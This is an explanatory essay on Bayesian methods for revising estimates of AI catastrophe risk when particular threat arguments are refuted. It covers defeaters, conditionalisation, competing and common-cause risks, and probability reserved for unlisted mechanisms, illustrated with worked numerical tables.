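# Updating AI Risk Estimates When Specific Threat Arguments Are Retired

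## What it means to retire a threat argument

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence often sum up their view in one number, the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, nicknamed P(doom). Estimates vary widely. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton thinks 10% is "not unreasonable", but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A forecasting project that involves the psychologist Philip Tetlock and uses AI systems to make the predictions put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

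Someone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe usually has particular threat mechanisms in mind, meaning specific causal routes by which AI could bring one about. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability at 20%, mainly because of one mechanism, and researchers then discredit that mechanism. How much the forecaster should revise the estimate depends on exactly what the researchers discredited. A critic who says the estimate should collapse because its main support is gone has not specified this, and neither has a defender who says it should hardly move because plenty of other things could still go wrong.

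### Credences and odds

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, a person's credences in a set of rival possibilities ought to be non-negative and sum to 1, so confidence taken from one possibility has to go somewhere else. The forecaster's 20% is a catastrophe estimate, a total over every mechanism, and it might break down like this:

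| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe through mechanism A | 8% |
| Catastrophe through mechanism B | 5% |
| Catastrophe through mechanism C | 3% |
| Catastrophe through some mechanism not on the list (the catch-all) | 4% |
| No catastrophe | 80% |

Each figure is the credence that a catastrophe will occur by that route, not just that the route exists. The forecaster treats the five rows as mutually exclusive, which lets the figures be added without double counting. This is a simplification, because two mechanisms could work together. The 4% for the catch-all is a placeholder, and how large it should be is a separate, hard question.

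Bayes' rule says how evidence should change a credence, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 8% means odds of 8 to 92. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule in this form:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that mechanism A will cause a catastrophe, and an experiment produces a result that is four times as probable if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is then 1/4, so odds of 8 to 92 become 2 to 92, and the credence in the hypothesis drops from 8% to about 2.1%. Even a striking result would leave the credence at 8% if it were equally probable either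 way, because its likelihood ratio would be 1.

This update is easy to get wrong in one's head. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a 13% chance of doom, ignores the arguments its author considers bad, and counts all the weak ones together as one bit of evidence, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. The post puts the result at 30%, but doubling odds of 13 to 87 gives 26 to 87, or 23%.

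### The argument and the mechanism

A threat argument is a set of reasons for thinking that a threat mechanism is real or likely. Refuting the argument is different from ruling out the mechanism, and much of the disagreement between the critic and the defender comes from confusing the two.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the arithmetic for the opposite situation, where a scientific report offers reassurance. A report that puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion has really given the probability of the disaster on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and S for the soundness of the argument. Then:

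P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S)

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening given a flaw, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

The same formula applies to an alarming argument. Suppose the forecaster thinks the argument for mechanism A has an even chance of being sound, and puts the probability of a catastrophe through A at 14% if it is sound and 2% if it is not. The average is 8%, the figure in the table. If a refutation then shows that the argument is unsound, the forecaster's credence falls to 2%. That 2% rests on support for A that the refutation does not address, such as a second argument or an analogy with another technology.

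A conclusion can even end up better supported after its main argument fails. Ord and colleagues describe such a case involving the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Its safety case relied partly on the observation that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. By then the collider had been running for five years on the flawed argument. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, and their new bound on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original two in a billion.

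### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the standard account of how new information can defeat an argument that was reasonable when first made. In his example, a person who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then says that some are not. His testimony is a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an *undercutting defeater* for Herbert's testimony. It removes the reason to believe Herbert without giving any reason to think he is wrong, since an incompetent ornithologist may still be right by accident.

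On Pollock's account, a conclusion stands as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. This is close to the defender's position, but it is too lenient for forecasters because it only determines whether to hold a belief, and they must also decide how probable the belief is. A forecaster who loses one of two independent arguments for mechanism A will normally end up with a lower credence in it, even though the other argument is intact.

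*Defeatism Defeated*, by Baker-Hytch and Benton, quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne's version of this distinction for probabilities. An undercutting defeater leaves a belief about as probable as it was before the original evidence arrived, while a rebutting defeater makes the belief likely to be false. For the forecaster, an undercutter takes A back to the 2% it had without the argument, and a rebutter can take it below that.

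Baker-Hytch and Benton object to this picture as a theory of knowledge, and one of their objections has a practical consequence for forecasters. In their example, someone in a factory sees red-looking widgets on a conveyor belt, and an employee then mentions that red lamps are shining on them. If the observer's evidence is "the widgets appear red", the news about the lamps cancels its support for the conclusion that they are red. But if the evidence already includes "the widgets are red", the news can't lower the probability of that conclusion. A forecaster who remembers "A is dangerous" instead of "a respected researcher argued that A is dangerous" has the same problem when the researcher's argument fails. Scott Sturgeon disputes Pollock's account of undercutting, holding that it also requires beliefs about what one's belief is based on. *Undercutting Defeat* replies that Pollock was roughly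 right about conclusions reached by inference. Threat arguments are inferences, so his simpler account is adequate here.

### Five kinds of retirement

An argument is retired when critics refute it, events make it obsolete, or its own proponents drop it. This definition covers at least five situations, which have quite different consequences for the 8% assigned to mechanism A.

The most drastic way to retire a threat argument is to demonstrate that its mechanism is impossible. This is the strongest kind of rebutting defeater, and it reduces the credence in A to zero or nearly zero. Ord and colleagues caution that such a demonstration establishes impossibility only if it is sound. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and they treat retraction rates as a lower bound on serious error.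 If the forecaster allows a 1% chance that the proof is flawed, and would return to 8% in that case, the credence in A is 0.08%, which is negligible for most purposes.

Sometimes an observation shows that a premise of the argument is false. The update then depends on whether the mechanism itself requires the premise or only the argument does. If A cannot operate unless the premise holds, credence in A should fall to zero. If A could also come about in some other way, some credence should remain. For example, suppose a forecaster gave the premise a 60% chance, and gave A a 10% chance if the premise is true and 5% if it is false. The forecaster's overall estimate for A was 8% before the observation and should now be 5%. The update also depends on which systems the observation covered, because a premise that is false of present AI systems may become true of later ones.

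An argument can fail even when all its premises hold, because the conclusion does not follow from them. This is a pure case of undercutting, so the probability of A returns to what it would be without the argument, which is 2% in the calculation above. Before adopting that figure, the forecaster should check whether a modest extra premise would repair the inference, as Tegmark and Bostrom's correction did for the collider argument.

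A threat argument may also be retired because a safeguard now blocks the mechanism, in which case the argument may have been right all along. If the safeguard would stop nine in ten of the catastrophes that A would otherwise cause, the risk from A falls to 0.8%, but only while somebody maintains the safeguard. The old argument is then a reason to keep the safeguard in place, and anyone who records the argument as a mistake may later vote to switch the safeguard off.

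Finally, people may stop making an argument that nobody has refuted. The only evidence is then their silence, and its weight depends on the likely reasons for it. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* considers a very clever opponent who used to send links in support of a position and then stops. The opponent may have given up on persuading the recipient, or may have run out of evidence. Proponents of a threat argument can also get bored, change jobs or decide that the point is too familiar to repeat. If the forecaster thinks such a silence has a 30% chance when A is a real threat and a 40% chance when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 3/4 and the probability of A falls from 8% to about 6%.

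### When a bad argument counts against its conclusion

The critic who wants the estimate to collapse may be committing the error described in Fallacy Files' *Bad Reasons Fallacy*, which is to conclude that a claim is false because an argument for it is bad. The inference fails because people sometimes give bad arguments for true claims. The page allows exceptions. A criminal court that presumes innocence should acquit if all the prosecution's arguments fail, and it is fair to reject a claim when the failed argument was the only possible one. Neither exception helps the critic much, since A is rarely the only route to catastrophe and one argument is rarely the only case for A.

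A bad argument may still be evidence against its conclusion, although some writers have come close to denying this. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, another LessWrong post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that the many embarrassing people who believe in flying saucers are no evidence against aliens, unless the presence of aliens would somehow make such believers rarer. The post mostly agrees, but adds that learning that people assert a claim for bad reasons can cancel the weight one had given to their assertions, though it can never make the claim less probable than it was before anyone spoke.

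*Updating on bad arguments* reaches the opposite conclusion with a short proof. The author gives a 10% chance to the claim that the last common ancestor of octopus and cuttlefish was intelligent. A smart friend named Richard believes the claim and is about to argue for it. One's credence now must equal the average of the credences one might hold after hearing him, weighted by how likely each is. So if a good argument would raise the 10%, a bad one must lower it. For example, if Richard has a one in four chance of producing a good argument, and a good one would raise the credence to 25%, then a bad one must lower it to 5%. A commenter objected that the order of events matters, because learning that Richard believes the claim should already have raised the credence above 10%. The author agreed, but thought the bad argument would still lower it below 10% if one had known beforehand that some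 smart people held the view.

The two posts disagree less than they seem to, because they are about different kinds of speakers. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, state a condition that covers both: the absence of good evidence counts against a claim when that absence is less probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This condition holds for an informed advocate who would have used a good argument if there were one, but not for people who would say the same thing whatever the facts.

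Harris and colleagues tested the idea on 95 students at Cardiff University, who judged whether a fictional applicant named James should get a place to study mathematics. Ratings fell when James's mathematics teacher wrote a reference saying only that James was punctual and tried to look smart. The same words had no reliable effect when they came from a tutor who met James once a term. Ratings rose when those words followed strong praise from the teacher.

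*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) found the same dependence on expectations among 723 participants in a game about hidden sticks. A contestant revealed one of five sticks to persuade a judge that the five were long, or short, on average. Among the 67% of participants who expected contestants to show their best stick, a weakly favourable one lowered average belief in the contestant's side to 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. Among the rest, the average was 50.1. These experiments suggest that most people make this inference naturally once they picture a motivated speaker, though the case for making it rests on the arithmetic.

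For mechanism A, this means that the 2% left after an undercutting refutation was provisional, because it rested on the assumption that the argument's failure removed support for A but was not itself evidence against A. Suppose the argument came from the best-informed proponent of A, who had a 60% chance of finding a good argument if the threat is real and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio for a bad argument is then 40 to 70, which lowers the probability of A from 2% to about 1.2%. If the argument had instead come from an anonymous commenter with a 10% chance of finding a good one if the threat is real and an 8% chance if it is not, the probability would fall only to about 1.96%.

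## Recalculating the total after one mechanism is ruled out

When the forecaster's credence in mechanism A falls, at least one other row of the table must rise to keep the total at 100%. The new catastrophe estimate depends on how the forecaster divides the freed probability between the other mechanisms and the row for no catastrophe.

### Deleting a row

In the simplest case, the forecaster fully accepts a proof that A is impossible, and the proof has no bearing on the other rows. The forecaster should then conditionalise, which means removing what the evidence excludes and rescaling the remaining credences to sum to 1. The rows other than A add up to 92%, so the forecaster divides each by 0.92. The table also shows what happens if proofs against B and C follow.

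| Hypothesis | At the start | Without A | Without A and B | Without A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 8% | – | – | – |
| Mechanism B | 5% | 5.4% | – | – |
| Mechanism C | 3% | 3.3% | 3.4% | – |
| Catch-all | 4% | 4.3% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 87.0% | 92.0% | 95.2% |
| **Catastrophe estimate** | **20%** | **13.0%** | **8.0%** | **4.8%** |

With A ruled out, the estimate is 12/92, or 13.0%, and with all three named mechanisms ruled out, it is 4/84, or 4.8%. Rescaling keeps the ratios between the remaining rows the same, so the "no catastrophe" outcome is 16 times as probable as B both before and after the proof against A. Ruling out all three mechanisms raises the catch-all from 4% to 4.8%, although nobody has learned anything about it, because its 4 points are now divided by 84 instead of 100.

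Ruling out A frees the 8 percentage points assigned to it. Conditionalising splits them in the ratio 80 to 12, so about 7 go to no catastrophe and 1 goes to the other mechanisms, and the total risk falls from 20% to about 13%. Subtracting 8 from 20 to get 12% would give all 8 points to no catastrophe, as if every future without A were safe. A forecaster who stays at 20%, reasoning that something else will cause the catastrophe if A does not, gives all 8 to the other mechanisms.

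Subtraction is off by only one point in this example, but the error grows with the estimate. If a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 90%, half of it through A, subtracting gives 45%. Conditionalising leaves 45 points of catastrophe and 10 points of safety, so the new estimate is 45/55, or about 82%.

Staying at 20% is not always a mistake, but it commits the forecaster to a specific claim. Before the proof, the odds of a catastrophe through some other mechanism against no catastrophe were 12 to 80. An estimate of 20% after the proof means odds of 20 to 80. Since new odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio:

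likelihood ratio = (20/80) ÷ (12/80) = 20/12 = 5/3

So A's failure must be 5/3 times as probable if another mechanism will cause a catastrophe as if none will. This could be true. For example, A might work only if a single company controls the most advanced AI, B might work only if many companies have it, and A might fail because the technology has spread. But a forecaster who keeps the old figure needs a reason of that sort, not just reluctance to give it up. The forecaster who subtracts and gets 12% also makes an assumption, though a milder one. That answer is right if A's failure is 10/11 as probable given another catastrophe as given none, which would make it slight evidence against a catastrophe from the other listed mechanisms. Whether failed arguments are evidence about unlisted mechanisms is a harder question, which comes later.

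### Evidence that falls short of proof

Most refutations make a mechanism less likely without ruling it out. For example, the experimental result in the previous section was a quarter as probable if A will cause a catastrophe as it was otherwise. The forecaster therefore multiplies A's row by 1/4, which reduces it from 8 to 2, and leaves the other rows unchanged. The rows now sum to 94, so the estimate is 14/94, or 14.9%. The experiment lowers the total by about 5 points, compared with about 7 for a proof that rules out A.

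Search teams do the same calculation after an unsuccessful search. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the hunt for an airliner that vanished over the Atlantic in June 2009. The team divided the probability of the wreck's position among 75,000 points on the seabed. After each unsuccessful search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities so that they summed to one.

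In one of those searches, ships listened for the beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. The analysts capped the sensors' chance of detecting a working beacon at 90%, because earlier searches had shown that such estimates tend to be optimistic, and they gave each beacon an 80% chance of surviving the crash. Overall, they estimated a 77% chance that the ships would have heard a wreck within range. They therefore multiplied the probability that the wreck was at each point the ships had covered by 0.23, instead of setting it to zero.

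The wreck was in the area that the ships had covered. Both beacons had apparently failed. When investigators recovered one and connected it to a fully charged battery, it produced no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) concludes that searchers who had ruled out this area would not have found the plane.

Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw an extra map that assumed both had failed, and the wreck turned out to lie in a high-probability part of that map. In hindsight, they would have preferred a single calculation that accounted for both possible beacon failure and the wreck's location. A forecaster can treat a refutation the same way by estimating the risk if it is sound and the risk if it is flawed, then averaging the two, weighted by the probability of each case. Ord and colleagues applied this formula to safety reports.

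Suppose the forecaster is 90% sure that the proof against A is sound, and would go back to 20% if it were not. The estimate is then 0.9 × 13.0% + 0.1 × 20%, or 13.7%. With 99% confidence it is 13.1%. Ord and colleagues point out that this correction matters mainly when the argument yields a very small probability, and here it adds less than a percentage point. It matters far more to someone whose whole estimate rested on A, because a one in ten chance of error leaves them at 0.8% instead of zero. If the forecaster has already allowed for a misleading experiment in setting the ratio of 1/4, applying this correction as well would count the same doubt twice.

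Ord and colleagues suggest arriving at a figure like 90% by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. A forecaster who answers 97%, 95% and 99% ends up at 91%. The model deserves particular suspicion. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant theory but left the role of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

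Some flaws are hard to list individually like this. After the crash, aircraft searched for floating debris and found nothing for almost six days. Stone and colleagues thought this so improbable that they put a 70% chance on the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. Forecasters can likewise assign some probability to an unknown flaw in a refutation that looks sound but conflicts with much other evidence.

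A second refutation helps if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. Two independent refutations that each have a 10% chance of being flawed have a 1% chance of both being flawed. If they depend on the same test of the same AI systems, it may be that either both are flawed or neither is, and then the chance stays at 10%. The airliner's beacons posed the same problem, because a crash that destroys one beacon is likely to destroy the one beside it. Stone and colleagues gave 75% of the weight to the beacons surviving or failing together and 25% to independence. With those weights, the chance that both refutations are flawed is 7.75%, so the second adds very little.

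### The desk with eight drawers

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, study a problem that shows the effect of a series of refutations. There is an 80% chance that your assistant put a letter in your desk, and if so, it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. You open the drawers one at a time and find them empty. After each empty drawer, how likely is it that the letter is in the desk, and how likely is it that the letter is in the next drawer?

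Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives a quick solution that adds two imaginary locked drawers to represent the 20% chance that the letter is somewhere else. Each of the ten drawers then has a 10% chance of holding the letter. After n drawers turn out to be empty, 10 − n remain, and 8 − n of those are in the real desk. So the chance that the letter is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is 1/(10 − n).

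| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

With each empty drawer, the chance that the letter is in the desk falls, while the chance that it is in the next drawer rises. Few people work this out unaided. Each empty drawer is evidence that the letter is elsewhere, but it also leaves fewer places in the desk where the letter could be. Falk and colleagues give the example of police searching a neighbourhood, house by house, for an escaped prisoner. The officers are right to grow more alert at each door, even as it becomes less likely that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood.

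The mistakes from the forecaster's table can also be made with the desk. After one drawer is found empty, subtracting its probability without rescaling gives the desk a 70% chance, while giving all the lost probability to the other drawers keeps it at 80%. The right answer, 77.8%, is much closer to 80% because most of the remaining probability is still inside the desk. In the forecaster's table, most of the remaining probability is on no catastrophe, so the right answer is closer to the result of subtracting.

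In the desk analogy, each drawer stands for a mechanism, the letter stands for the catastrophe, and finding a drawer empty stands for ruling a mechanism out. Suppose a forecaster spreads an estimate of 20% evenly over eight mechanisms, at 2.5% each. The 80% chance of no catastrophe then corresponds to 32 imaginary locked drawers instead of two, and after n refutations the total is (8 − n)/(40 − n). It falls to 11.1% after four refutations and 3.0% after seven, while the credence in each surviving mechanism rises from 2.5% to 3.0%. A forecaster who feels that the last mechanism has become more likely is therefore right, but the increase is tiny if the initial estimate was low.

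Ruling out one mechanism makes the others much more likely only for someone who began close to certain of a catastrophe. Falk and colleagues cite the story in which Sherlock Holmes deduces that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl, and the busts are smashed one after another. Since Holmes has no doubt that the pearl is in one of them, each empty bust makes the remaining ones more likely to contain it. A person who was just as certain of an AI catastrophe could see critics refute one mechanism after another without lowering their total estimate at all.

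The desk analogy is misleading in three ways, however. The drawers are equally likely to hold the letter, but the mechanisms differ in probability, so the new total depends on which one is ruled out. Ruling out A lowers the original 20% estimate to 13.0%, while ruling out C alone would lower it only to 17.5%. Someone can open each of the eight drawers, but no one can examine the catch-all category directly. The letter also stays in place during the search, whereas new AI systems may make it necessary to reconsider an excluded mechanism.

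The search may also be less orderly than the one in the problem. Falk and colleagues consider a distracted professor who forgets which drawers she has already tried. After four random looks, the probability that the letter is in the desk is 70%, a little higher than after a methodical search, but the probability for any given drawer has dropped from 10% to 8.8%. Broad safety tests that probe an AI system at random resemble her search, in that each clean result makes every mechanism a little less probable.

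Another difference is that researchers choose what to investigate and what to publish. Falk and colleagues warn that counting the remaining places gives wrong answers in puzzles such as the television game *Let's Make a Deal*, where the host knows which door hides the prize and avoids opening it. Suppose a laboratory has promised to clear either A or B, and never clears a mechanism that will cause a catastrophe. If B will cause one, the laboratory has to clear A. If neither will, it tosses a coin. When it announces that A is harmless, the forecaster should keep the full 5 points for B but halve the points for C, the catch-all and no catastrophe. The estimated risk of catastrophe is then 8.5/48.5, or 17.5%, with B at 10.3%. Removing A and rescaling the rest gives 13.0%, which is right only if the announcement was equally probable in all the remaining futures.

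### Mechanisms that overlap

Several threat mechanisms can be real at once, though sorting rules can hide the overlap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) divides the ways AI could lead to nearly everyone's death into five categories: killing that nobody intended, and killing intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by AI itself. Some scenarios fit more than one category, so the taxonomy makes the categories exclusive by assigning each scenario to the first one it fits. If that category is ruled out, the scenario may still be possible because it also fits another.

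Suppose three independent mechanisms each have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if nothing else does so first. Adding the figures overstates the total at 90%, because it counts some futures two or three times. The chance that none of the three causes a catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%, so the total risk is 65.7%. If one mechanism is ruled out, the chance of no catastrophe rises to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and the total risk falls by 14.7 points to 51%.

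The gain from removing a mechanism therefore depends on how dangerous the others are. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives an example with two independent catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%), while raising the 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% × 80%). Likewise, if the two other mechanisms in the example above each carried a 90% risk, removing the 30% one would lower the total only from 99.3% to 99%. When all the risks are small, the overlap hardly matters. Three independent mechanisms at 3% each give a total of 8.7%, close to the simple sum of 9%.

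When a mechanism is ruled out, some of its share of the risk passes to the mechanisms that would have struck later. Suppose A threatens the world in the 2030s, B in the 2040s and C in the 2050s, each with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if the world gets that far. A causes the catastrophe in 30% of futures, B in 21% (30% of the remaining 70%) and C in 14.7%, for a total of 65.7%. If A is ruled out, the futures it would have ended go on to face B and then C, and 51% of them still end in catastrophe. Of A's 30 percentage points, 15.3 therefore pass to B and C, and the total falls by only 14.7 points, to 51%. B now accounts for 30 points and C for 21, although neither is more dangerous than before.

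Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. A disease may cause few deaths because it is seldom fatal or because its victims usually die of something else first, and *Generic solution of the heterogeneity-induced competing risk problem in survival analysis* (van Baardewijk, Garmo and colleagues, 2013) explains that the number of deaths alone does not show which. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* adds that, since everyone dies exactly once, fewer deaths from one cause must eventually mean more from others. AI risk differs because the world may never suffer an AI catastrophe, so removing one mechanism can prevent a catastrophe rather than just postpone it.

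Overlap can also make the total wrong when a mechanism is ruled out by deleting its row and rescaling the rest. In the example with three decades, the rows are 30%, 21%, 14.7% and 34.3% for no catastrophe. Deleting A's row gives 35.7/70, which is the correct 51%, but deleting C's row gives 51/85.3, or 59.8%. This is too high because C's row contains only the futures in which C strikes after A and B have failed to. A proof that C is impossible also excludes futures in which A or B strikes and C would have struck later. Putting the ruled-out mechanism at the top of the list before deleting it corrects the error, because its row then includes every future in which it would have operated.

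The forecaster's original table has this weakness if its mechanisms are independent threats that operate over the same period. *The adult mortality profile by cause of death*, a study of ten Latin American countries, uses a demographic tool for that situation called a "cause-deleted life table", which sets the death rate from one cause to zero, holds the others constant and recalculates how long people live. In the forecaster's table, A accounts for 8 of the 20 points, or 40% of the risk. If that share is the same throughout the period, removing A leaves 60% of the risk at every moment, and the chance of getting through the whole period rises from 0.8 to 0.8 raised to the power 0.6, or 87.5%. The new estimate is 12.5%, only half a point below the 13.0% for exclusive mechanisms, so the simpler method will usually do for estimates of this size.

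### Mechanisms with a common cause

The assumption that the other risks stay constant is much more questionable. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* discusses how long a lifelong heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54 would have lived without the cancer. If he had avoided it by never smoking, his risk of heart disease and diabetes would have been lower too, and he might have lived considerably longer, but if chemotherapy had cured him, those risks would have remained.

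AI threats have common causes. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) analyses an argument whose first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful. If scientific barriers or a ban on research prevent that, all the mechanisms that depend on such systems fail together.

Suppose the precondition has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, mechanisms A, B and C each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, they have none, so each has a 30% chance overall. The total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 46.8%. If engineers build a safeguard that blocks only A, the total falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.4), or 42%. But if the forecaster learns that A will not happen without learning why, the total falls to 24%, because the reason may be that the precondition is false, and the probability that it holds drops from 50% to 29%.

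| How three 30% mechanisms are related | Total before | Total after one goes |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | 90% | 85.7% |
| Independent | 65.7% | 51% |
| Common precondition, safeguard blocks one | 46.8% | 42% |
| Common precondition, one will not happen for an unknown reason | 46.8% | 24% |

A refutation that showed the precondition to be false would reduce the total to zero. The forecaster therefore has to ask why A failed, because a flaw in an assumption that all three mechanisms need should also lower the estimates for B and C, while a flaw specific to A leaves them roughly unchanged.

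Observation may never show how the mechanisms depend on one another. Van Baardewijk and colleagues describe a theorem that Anastasios Tsiatis proved in 1975: for any pattern of dependence between causes of death, there is a set of independent causes that would produce exactly the same records of who died when and of what. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (2018) accordingly warns that estimating one risk with the competing risks eliminated requires untestable assumptions. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) identifies the ratio of two effects under one such assumption, but notes that without any, the possible answers span a wide and uninformative range. A forecaster of AI catastrophes has nothing comparable to the many death records these statisticians use, and so has to judge how the mechanisms depend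 on one another. It is better to state that judgement than to leave it implicit in the arithmetic.

A forecaster can also calculate the total by taking the mechanisms in order and asking how likely each is if the earlier ones fail. Cappelen and colleagues do this for routes to survival, using the example of a castaway whom either of two companies might rescue. The relevant probability for the second company is the chance that it sends a boat if the first does not. Leonard Dung, in a commentary on their paper, proposes treating routes to destruction the same way and adding up the results. In the example with a common precondition, A contributes 30 percentage points, B adds 12 from futures where A fails, and C adds 4.8 from futures where both fail, for the same total of 46.8%. If the forecaster then learns that A will not happen, the new estimate is 16.8/70, or 24%, with no further judgement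 needed. Dung cautions that such a sum is only a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, because the list may omit important routes.

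## How much probability to reserve for unknown mechanisms

The forecaster's 4% for mechanisms not on the list was a placeholder, but this catch-all makes up more of the catastrophe estimate each time a listed mechanism is refuted. Once proofs have ruled out A, B and C, the catch-all is the whole estimate. A forecaster who starts with 4% there ends at 4.8%. Starting with 1% there and 83% on no catastrophe leads to 1.2%, while starting with 10% and 74% leads to 11.9%. Forecasters who agree about every named mechanism can therefore end with estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

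### "Something else"

Statisticians were arguing decades ago about how to treat hypotheses nobody has listed. Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints a discussion between George Barnard and Leonard Savage, first published in 1962. Barnard pointed out that probabilities sum to 1 only if they cover every possibility, and he doubted that anyone can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Savage answered that the list can always be completed with "something else", whose probability he expected to be very small. Barnard replied that we do not know how probable it is that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Dennis Lindley, who sided with Savage, called the probability of the missing hypotheses ε and said he did not care how large it was as long as it was not 1. Barnard remarked that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance"; mathematicians normally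 use ε for tiny quantities.

Savage had already used the word "catch-all", but philosophers usually trace the idea to Abner Shimony's 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a simple example from medicine. When doctors discover a new disease, it moves from the catch-all to the list of named possible causes of their patients' symptoms.

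Shimony thought the catch-all should get a large probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), reports that Shimony based this on experience. Hypotheses that serious scientists propose sometimes succeed, so none should start at zero. But science is difficult, so each should start fairly low, which leaves a fairly high probability that nobody has yet thought of the right answer.

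Savage's "very small" and Shimony's "fairly high" apply to different kinds of cases. Savage was thinking of cases like measuring the melting point of the element californium, where the surprise would be that it has no melting point because it turns straight to gas or behaves like glass. Shimony was thinking of fundamental theories. A forecast of how a new technology could cause a catastrophe seems closer to Shimony's case. But some theory of light has to be true, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen, and the forecaster's list already has a row for that outcome. Shimony's reasoning therefore supports giving unknown mechanisms a large share of the catastrophe estimate, but it doesn't support making the estimate itself large.

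### Which calculations the missing likelihood blocks

Salmon's objection to the catch-all concerns its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood for every hypothesis, but the catch-all combines hypotheses that nobody has formulated. Some of them would make the evidence certain and others would make it very improbable, so assigning them a single likelihood would mean guessing how science will develop.

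Suppose a laboratory runs a large safety test on its newest AI system and finds nothing wrong. The forecaster can estimate how probable a clean result was under each listed hypothesis, but not under the catch-all hypothesis, so that probability has to be left as an unknown, x.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a clean result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 8% | 50% | 4.0 |
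| Mechanism B | 5% | 80% | 4.0 |
| Mechanism C | 3% | 80% | 2.4 |
| No catastrophe | 80% | 90% | 72.0 |
| Catch-all | 4% | x | between 0 and 4 |

The forecaster can still compare listed rows without knowing x. A was 1.6 times as probable as B and is now equally probable. Salmon recommends working only with such ratios, because the catch-all cancels out of them. The forecaster cannot calculate the new catastrophe estimate exactly, because every row has to be divided by a sum that includes the catch-all. But x is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the estimate must therefore lie between 12.6% and 16.7%, which is precise enough for many purposes.

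The range is narrow only because the listed hypotheses predicted the evidence fairly well. Suppose AI systems start to behave in a way that had a 0.1% chance under every listed hypothesis. The products for the listed rows then add up to 0.096, while the catch-all's product could be anything from zero to 4, so its new credence could be anything from zero to 97.7%. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) discusses the shortcut of leaving out implausible alternatives when estimating how probable the evidence is if a theory is false. The shortcut fails in cases like this because a row that starts with 4% can outweigh all the others.

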